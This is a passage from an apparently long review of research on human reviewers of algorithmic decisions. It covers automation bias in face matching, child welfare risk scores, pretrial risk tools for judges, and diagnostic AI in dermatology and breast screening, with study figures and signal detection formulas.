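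The ratio after review is the software's ratio multiplied by the ratio of the reviewers' two miss rates. An other-race effect as strong as White participants showed with Asian faces, 37 percent against 21 percent, would make the ratio about 1.8 times as large. Reviewers who missed 20 percent of the false results for white people would remove the difference only if they missed no more than about one in 690 of those for Black people. Even the forensic examiners in the 2018 test made highly confident false matches more often than that.

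The gap in absolute numbers matters more to people who might come under suspicion. If reviewers missed 20 percent of false results, they would remove 440 in searches for Black people and about three in searches for white people. Searches for Black people would still account for 99 percent of the remaining false results.

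## How the algorithm's answer influences the reviewer

Most of the error rates in the previous section come from people who compared faces without seeing an algorithm's answer. In a semi-automated decision, the reviewer usually sees the algorithm's answer before deciding.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, uses the term "aversion bias" for the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice on principle. Automation bias raises the reviewer miss rate, and aversion bias leads to more wrong overrides. The same person can make both mistakes, and people did in most of the experiments below.

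### Ability to see an error and willingness to object

A reviewer may accept a false match because the two faces look the same to them, or because they have doubts but let the machine's answer stand. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures these causes separately. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity, and that the reviewer answers "same person" when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from same-person pairs and different-person pairs, in standard deviations:

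d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", *F* is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion *c* is 0 for a reviewer who favors neither answer and rises as the reviewer becomes more willing to answer "different". When software proposes a match, answering "different" means disagreeing with it, so a reviewer with a higher criterion is more willing to disagree.

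Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how a label changes people's answers. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some booklets had no labels. In the others, each pair had a label stating that a computer, or another person, had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. Half of the volunteers with labeled booklets saw a given pair labeled as the same person and half saw it labeled as different people, so the labels contained no information about the right answer.

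| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Labeling two faces "same person" made volunteers more willing to call them a match, but no better at telling faces apart. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers accepted them as a match 25 percent of the time with the "same person" label, compared with 17 percent when the label was correct. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the "same person" label also led volunteers to accept more genuine matches.

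Fysh and Bindemann's earlier study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), also found that accuracy fell when labels were wrong. It suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Such distraction should lower d′. Howard and colleagues found no clear drop, but their d′ estimate for the "same person" label was somewhat lower than the others, so a small loss of attention remains possible.

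Labels from a computer and from a person had almost identical effects, even though 18 percent of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8 percent distrusted a computer's. An investigating officer who knows that a trained operator has confirmed a match may therefore lean towards accepting it, just as the operator leaned towards the software's answer.

### How much deference is reasonable

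The labels in that experiment were worthless, but a real algorithm's answer is evidence, and a sensible reviewer should give it some weight. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the odds that the faces show different people, multiplied by how many times worse a false match is than a missed one. Suppose 90 percent of an algorithm's proposed matches are right. The table shows what the best possible criterion would produce for a weak and a strong reviewer, if the faces that mislead the algorithm are no harder than others for the reviewer.

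| Reviewer's d′ | Cost of a false match relative to a missed one | False matches accepted | Right matches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | Equal | 85% | 1% |
| 3.0 | Equal | 22% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 10 times | 23% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 10 times | 6% | 7% |

A weak reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept nearly everything, including 85 percent of the false matches. So a reviewer can miss many errors without being careless, because accepting most answers is reasonable when the algorithm is good and the task is hard. If told to be more sceptical, this reviewer would catch more false matches but also reject more than a quarter of the correct ones. Only greater ability reduces both kinds of mistake. Ability also seems to help people use advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the people who did best with a face recognition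 system's help tended to be those who were already good at matching faces without it.

### Hard cases

People rely on the machine more when they are unsure, which is also when they are less able to notice its errors. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied both the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the machine. Their 320 online participants each judged 30 pairs of faces. After each answer, they saw the machine's suggestion and could change their answer. The table gives average accuracy before and after the suggestion, with 20 people in each group.

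| Machine's accuracy | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | 67% → 67% | 57% → 57% |
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On the easier pairs, people's accuracy rose more than a third of the way to the good machine's, but fell only about a twentieth of the way to the bad machine's. On the harder pairs, it moved a fifth of the way towards the good machine's and a third of the way towards the bad machine's. People who judged the harder pairs also rated the bad machines about as useful as the good one.

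The result is relevant to the cases in which a good machine errs, even though no police force would buy a machine that is wrong 95 percent of the time. It is better evidence about missed matches than about false matches, because 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person and the inaccurate machine mostly labelled those pairs as different people.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, also found that people followed the machine more often when they were uncertain. Their 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer and a confidence level, and then saw the answer of a machine that was right 92.3 percent of the time. When the machine was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33 percent of the cases where they had been guessing, 15 percent where they had answered "probably" and 7 percent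 where they had answered "definitely". Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that surgical masks, which make faces harder to compare, also increased the influence of an algorithm's decisions.

### Large errors that look ordinary

One defence of human review is that people may overlook small errors but will stop the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with a forecasting task. Participants, mostly students in Switzerland, read short profiles of American pupils and received a prediction of each pupil's rank in a national mathematics test, on a scale of 100. One group of 184 could adjust the predictions, while another group of 108 had to accept them.

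People adjusted 60 percent of the predictions that were off by at least 26 points and 64 percent of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust, they moved the worst predictions by 9.6 points on average and the others by 11.3. Human adjustment made the final predictions slightly less accurate, increasing the error from 17.4 points to 18.0.

These reviewers were paying attention, since they changed nearly two thirds of the predictions, but they were limited by having only the profile that the algorithm had used. A prediction is very inaccurate when a pupil does much better or worse than similar pupils, and nothing in the profile shows which pupils will do so. A reviewer can stop a large error only if it looks wrong or if they have other information.

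### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make decisions less accurate than the machine's own. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the machine's help raised people's accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. They changed 1,513 wrong answers to right ones after seeing a correct verdict from the machine, and only 138 right answers to wrong ones after seeing an incorrect verdict. But the machine alone would have scored 92.3 percent, so the people reviewing its verdicts introduced far more errors than they removed.

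Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, told Londoners that a face recognition system had been over 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. The system then made no errors on the study's 160 pairs of faces, but every participant disagreed with it at least once, so none got a perfect score.

Whether reviewers accept the advice also seems to depend on how it would affect the person being judged. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read true and false statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, together with the verdict of a fictitious lie detector. The more accurate of two versions had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, but people who used it reached only 0.76. The other version was barely better than chance, at 0.54, and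 people did not significantly improve on it.

Users of the accurate version adjusted its verdicts on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). They moved accusations of lying about 17 points towards truth, but findings of truth only 3 points towards lying. They also moved further from accusations that the machine made with high confidence. The scale may partly explain this last pattern, because a verdict near one end leaves more room to disagree, but it cannot explain why people treated accusations and findings of truth so differently. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and find it socially risky to call someone a liar.

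Police operators may not share this reluctance. They are looking for a suspect, and a match is only a lead, so accepting it may not feel like accusing someone.

Sometimes the algorithm's answer has little effect on the reviewer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two models of similar accuracy scored every applicant from 1 to 10 and gave more than 70 percent of them different scores. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing them the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and treated the score as one input among many. Admissions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers were ignoring errors or good advice.

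### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may follow advice selectively, accepting it mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people assessed defendants with an algorithm's help. Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

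Selective adherence can create a gap in error rates between groups even when the algorithm has none. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rates 100 Black and 100 white defendants as high risk, and reviewers accept 50 of the errors about Black defendants and 30 of those about white defendants. An audit of the algorithm alone would find equal error rates, but the final decisions would wrongly treat 50 Black defendants and 30 white ones as high risk. In signal detection terms, reviewers may demand less evidence before agreeing that a Black defendant is dangerous, even if they are no worse at telling which Black defendants are dangerous.

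### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A possible remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments with mock criminal cases. In the first, 150 people judged three cases from witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. In the third case, the AI system's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged it afterwards.

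The benefit disappeared once people saw the wrong answer. When the group that judged first had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, only 43 percent gave the right verdict, compared with 34 percent of the group that had seen it from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group agreed with the AI, but nearly half chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had the same outcome. Of those who judged first, 31 percent gave the right verdict in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30 percent of the others.

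In the face matching studies by Hua and Estévez-Almenzar, participants answered before they saw the algorithm's answer, and in both studies many still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Two older studies that Agudo and colleagues cite were more favourable to judging first. In one, on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. In the other, on choosing healthier food, people who judged first followed fewer wrong suggestions.

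Judging before seeing the algorithm's answer reliably protects the reviewer's first judgement, so it makes sense to keep that judgement on record and not let the reviewer quietly replace it. Agudo and colleagues propose, but did not test, an arrangement in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else settles any disagreement.

### Hiding scores and changing the display

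Police Scotland tells its operators to disregard similarity scores. Whether hiding the scores helps depends on what operators still see. Mueller and colleagues showed one group the system's similarity score for each pair, with an explanation of the threshold, and showed another group only the system's verdict of match or mismatch. Only 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches, to reflect how rare impostors are in real identity checks.

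People who saw the algorithm's scores and people who saw only its verdicts improved equally in d′, but the verdict-only group leaned more towards "match" and so missed more mismatches. People who saw scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold, whereas the verdict-only group gained as much confidence from a borderline match as from a clear one. Hiding the score but showing the verdict therefore made review worse for checks of a single identity.

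Confidence scores on a candidate list can mislead reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a suspect's photograph with three look-alikes, none of them the suspect as far as the researchers knew. The researchers randomly assigned each look-alike a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, people rated the face with the top score 4.2 on average and the face with the bottom score 3.2.

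The scores did not change whom people picked. Of the 110 who chose someone, about a third chose each candidate. Most participants failed a memory check on what they had seen, so the scores might have more influence on people who pay closer attention. It may be more worrying that about three quarters of participants identified an innocent person.

The order of a list can also influence the reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have therefore proposed removing the scores and shuffling every list. That should stop the ranking from misleading people, but it also removes useful information, since the right person, if present, is usually near the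 top.

The number of faces shown at once also affects people's choices. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces modelled on the Italian police system. When the right person was absent, people wrongly picked a stranger less often if they saw eight faces at a time than if they saw four or one. They had to memorise the target face first, though they could call it up again for comparison, so the result may not apply to operators who keep the probe image on the screen.

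### A second reviewer who does not know the first one's view

None of these experiments directly compared second reviewers who knew the first reviewer's answer with those who did not. The case for hiding that answer rests on the finding by Howard and colleagues that a label from a person sways people as much as one from a computer. By their figures, a reviewer who sees no label accepts 19 percent of false matches. If two such reviewers make independent mistakes, both accept 3.6 percent of false matches. If the second reviewer knows that the first said "same person", both accept about 4.8 percent.

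The real figures would be higher, because the same look-alikes tend to fool both reviewers. Requiring both to agree would also reject about half of the genuine matches, since each reviewer rejects about 30 percent of them in this test. Sending disagreements to a third person would reject fewer.

Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs who worked together on face matching did better than individuals, but either no better than the more able member of the pair or worse than combining two independent judgements should allow.

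### Explanations and warnings

Barot names opaque algorithms and misplaced trust as the two main obstacles to effective review, and recommends giving reviewers a way to interpret an algorithm's output. Barot does not test this recommendation, and none of the face matching experiments compared reviewers with and without an explanation. The closest evidence is about showing reviewers the system's confidence, which indicates how certain an answer is but not why. This helped Mueller's participants judge when to rely on the machine, but in the lie detection study, people departed most from the accusations made with the highest confidence. Explanations could go wrong in the same way, so studies would need to measure separately how they affect reviewers' decisions when the algorithm is wrong and when it is right.

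General warnings have done little to help. Hua and colleagues note that participants in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments followed the labels even when instructed to ignore them. In Hua and colleagues' own study, participants knew the machine's exact accuracy but still accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

A more specific warning did better in one case. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested a machine whose accuracy fell from 95 to 50 to 5 percent during the session. Some people saw a notice each time the machine changed, which did not say whether the new one was better or worse. On the easier pairs, people's accuracy fell from 71 to 67 percent without the notice and from 70 to 69 percent with it. With 20 people in each group, a difference that small could be chance, and on the harder pairs the notice made no clear difference. A warning that prompts people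 to look again helps only if they can then see the error.

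## Whether human review corrects errors in child welfare, courts and medicine

In most of the experiments on faces, reviewers had only the photographs that the algorithm had compared. Child welfare staff, judges and doctors often know facts about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as what a caller said on the telephone an hour ago. This should make them better at catching its errors, and some are, but many are not. It is also often hard to establish which decisions were errors.

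### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports concerns about a child, the tool uses county records about the family, such as past reports and criminal history, to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Hotline staff then decide whether to send an investigator. The tool marks the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, but a supervisor can override that requirement.

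During the tool's first 17 months, some scores were wrong because the software sometimes read a zero where the county's records held a different value. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared staff decisions on 11,802 reports with the score on the screen and the score the tool should have shown. Most of the wrong scores were slightly off.

Staff considered more than the displayed score when deciding which cases to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those in the first group and 15 percent of the others. This suggests that staff had recognised real problems that the displayed score understated.

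Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked only because of the fault. The correct score is only the model's estimate, and some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57 percent does not measure how often reviewers were wrong. But the small difference between the two rates suggests that staff found it harder to dismiss a false alarm than to notice a missing one. They also needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss an alarm.

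The fault affected how the tool read the records, but staff could still open the records themselves and had also heard the allegation. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these employees had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret a family's file without a score. Staff who start work after an algorithm is in place may never learn to do this.

### What staff knew that the algorithm did not

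Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed 13 of the county's hotline caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. The staff's most common complaint was that the score depended too much on a family's past contact with public services. A family that used private therapists had fewer county records than one that relied on public clinics, so it could get a lower score even if both had the same problems.

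Staff also thought the tool gave too little weight to the current report. In one case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the caseworker wanted one because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before. In another case, a family with a long history of public services received the highest score, 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would not protect him.

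Old records can be accurate but of little use in judging a child's present safety. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

These examples show why staff disagreed with the tool, but they don't show that the staff were right. A caseworker who dismisses an old conviction may be discarding useful evidence, since an algorithm can learn from thousands of cases whether such convictions predict harm.

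### Staff discretion and racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues also compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone, assuming it sent every case with a score of 15 or more for investigation. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues redid the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table uses their results to show the share of children whose cases led to an investigation. It leaves out cases in which staff had no choice.

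| | Black children | White children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff overrides therefore made the racial gap much smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. The comparison is not quite even, because the tool alone would have selected about 59 percent of these children for investigation, while staff selected about 47 percent. But the ratio between the groups was also lower with staff, at 1.16 instead of 1.36.

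Some staff told the researchers that they took into account bias in who gets reported. Others said they did not consider race at all. Their overrides could still narrow the racial gap, because Black families in the county had more contact with public services on average, and staff gave that contact less weight than the tool did.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call this comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work alone. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Beforehand, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, mostly in the high-risk cases where investigation had become the default.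 It also roughly halved the gap in how often authorities removed children from their homes within three months.

Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can reflect other changes in the same period, but their result is compatible with the table. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether the algorithm improved on staff decisions, while Cheng and colleagues tested whether staff improved on the algorithm's. The tool and staff may have moderated each other, with the tool making staff more consistent in high-risk cases and staff discounting some of the history that raised Black families' scores.

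A smaller racial gap does not prove fewer errors. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the authorities removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was right in 51.0 percent of cases and staff in 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool alone was right in 48.4 percent and staff in 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the figures could not show whether staff or the tool was more accurate.

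Better data would not fully solve the problem, because the decision itself changes the outcome. An investigation may cause a removal or bring help that prevents one, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child after the opposite decision. Staff also told the researchers that they were judging whether a child was safe now, which differs from predicting whether the authorities will remove the child within two years.

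### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided part of this problem by measuring harm with hospital records. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed to foster care within two years.

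The score summarised the family's past contact with child welfare and social services but did not include the current allegation. The teams heard the full allegation before they saw the score. They knew what the score left out, and their training included examples where following the score would have been a mistake. For instance, state law would require an investigation if a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score.

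Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although chance could explain a difference of that size (*p* = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (*p* = 0.046). For scale, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children.

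The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate at each level of risk, rather than by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of cases with or without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than before. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm.

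Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The discussion notes offer some support for this, since teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a concern was new or old. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have fared by ranking the children in the control group by score and supposing that the county had investigated the top 30 percent. For children whom staff had investigated but the algorithm would not have, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. For children whom the algorithm would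 have investigated but staff had not, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

The teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic benefits, even with an assumption that favoured the algorithm, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The trial is therefore good evidence that the algorithm helped people, but weaker evidence that they improved on its decisions.

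The results on race point in the same direction as Allegheny's, but only 170 children in the sample were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower half of the risk range than other children in that half. When teams had the score, they investigated both groups at similar rates. Following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it, but teams that used the score largely avoided this increase.

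### Judges and risk scores

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or face another arrest if released before trial. Judges can override it, and they also see and hear things that it does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, describe the two predictions as

Ŷ_M = f(X)

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

The algorithm's prediction Ŷ_M depends on recorded facts *X*, such as age and past arrests. The judge's prediction Ŷ_H also depends on relevant facts *U* that the algorithm lacks and on noise ε. *U* might include a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. Noise includes the judge's tiredness and much of the defendant's manner in court, which a judge may mistake for evidence. An override is useful only when *U* affects the judge's prediction more than ε does.

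*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested 554 ordinary people online. Each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. The profiles contained the five facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked. Courts had released all of the defendants before trial, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

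Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate were less accurate than the algorithm. In a second experiment, described in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, almost every way of presenting the algorithm's advice made people more accurate than they were without it. Later summaries of this research seem to conflict because some compare advised people with the algorithm and others compare them with people who had no advice. Advice can improve people's predictions even when their changes make the algorithm's estimates less accurate.

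To measure how far the algorithm moved people's estimates for a defendant, Green and Chen used

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *r* is the algorithm's estimate, *t* is the average estimate of people who saw it and *c* is the average of those who did not. If people without advice put the risk at 30 percent, the algorithm puts it at 50 percent and people who see that figure answer 40 percent, the influence is 0.5. When the algorithm's estimate was the higher one, its influence was about 26 percent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36 percent more likely to go above the algorithm's estimate when the defendant was Black.

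Real judges have more information than these participants, but on average it has not helped them much. Kentucky has required its judges to consider a risk score in pretrial decisions since 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants. According to Green and Chen, the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then gradually fell back.

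One analysis that Green and Chen cite found that the tool had no effect on racial gaps in Kentucky, but the economist Alex Albright found that they widened. According to Cheng and colleagues, Albright also found a larger gap than under the algorithm's recommendations alone. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Overrides by Kentucky judges thus seem to have had the opposite effect from those by Allegheny's hotline staff.

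In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave the scores some weight, but the scores did not detectably reduce reoffending or imprisonment. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. An earlier version of the study found no clear statewide change in racial gaps, but it did find a relative increase in Black defendants' sentences in the courts that seemed to use the scores most.

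Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many government decisions weigh risk against other goals, so a better prediction need not lead to a better decision. For example, a lenient sentence for a 19-year-old with a high risk score is an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may be sound if the judge considers young people less culpable. Counting every departure from the score as a mistake would therefore exaggerate how often judges go wrong.

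*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines how well individual judges make bail decisions when they override an algorithm. Researchers can observe whether defendants miss court only if they are released, so the economists developed a method to allow for this. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random. The other 10 percent did better.

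The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking facts. Every judge in such a court can hear the defendant and the lawyers, so access to information alone does not explain the difference. It also depends on whether a judge can tell which information is useful.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find that judges often override the scores and that there is little evidence on when this helps.

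### Doctors and diagnostic software

Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or the later course of the illness, so errors are easier to identify than in child welfare. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Matthew Groh and colleagues showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38 percent of the time and the primary-care doctors 19 percent. Both groups were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

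Suggestions from an AI system raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than 33 percent in relative terms. But they widened the gap in the primary-care doctors' accuracy between images of light and dark skin. The researchers had designed the system to be fair across skin tones, so the wider gap probably came from how these doctors used its suggestions, which an audit of the software alone would have missed. The doctors worked from photographs, without the examination and medical history that would normally give them information the system lacked.

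A much larger trial, MASAI, tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software scored the mammograms first, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. False alarms rose from 1.4 to 1.5 percent, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent.

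More detected cancers can mean that radiologists found slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women develop symptoms of cancer between screenings, since screening missed some of those cancers. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could explain the difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse.

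MASAI shows that radiologists using AI can match or exceed two radiologists working without it. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it does not show how many of the software's errors the radiologists corrected. Part of the gain may have come from giving the highest-risk mammograms more attention.

Few trials examine how reviewers change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm repeatedly. Wang and Baiocchi separate the overall effect of assistance into two parts:

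overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the algorithm's help. The habituation effect is the further change from having had that help before. Suppose a tool raises a doctor's accuracy by 6 percentage points on first use, but the doctor gradually checks less carefully and loses 4 of them. A short trial would show a gain of 6 points, although the lasting gain is 2. Habituation can also improve accuracy if doctors learn which suggestions to distrust.

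Another measure, called the skilling effect, compares people who lose the algorithm after using it with people who never had it. A negative value would mean that relying on the tool had weakened the skill needed to catch its errors. A trial could use this measure to test De-Arteaga and colleagues' concern about new hotline staff.

### When people improve on the algorithm

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means the combination did better than either alone.

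| Comparison | Average *g* |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent.

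A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Grimon and Mills draw on the meta-analysis to explain their own trial, in which social workers had expertise the algorithm lacked and knew where their expertise lay. But, as with face matching, a less accurate reviewer can still help, here by intervening only when they know something decisive. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people and AI the same information, so people had little chance to do this.

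Bayes' rule shows how strong that knowledge has to be. Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. An override raises accuracy only if the algorithm's answer is more likely wrong than right, which requires

*e* / (1 − *e*) × likelihood ratio > 1

Here the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the reviewer's reason for doubt arises when the algorithm is wrong than when it is right. To justify an override, the ratio must be above 4 if the algorithm is wrong 20 percent of the time, and above 19 if it is wrong 5 percent of the time. A reviewer therefore needs a stronger reason to override a more accurate algorithm.

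A payslip that contradicts an averaged income easily passes this test. So does the fact that a child is already in custody, if the decision is whether to visit the home to protect that child. A defendant's nervous manner probably doesn't, since innocent and reliable people are also nervous in court. The test is less strict when the algorithm's error would do much more harm than a wrong override, as when a child may be in danger.

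Reviewers also have to know how good their own reasons are. In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate. Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were also unrelated to its actual accuracy. An organisation that asked such reviewers to override the algorithm only when they felt sure would probably get mistaken overrides from its less accurate reviewers.

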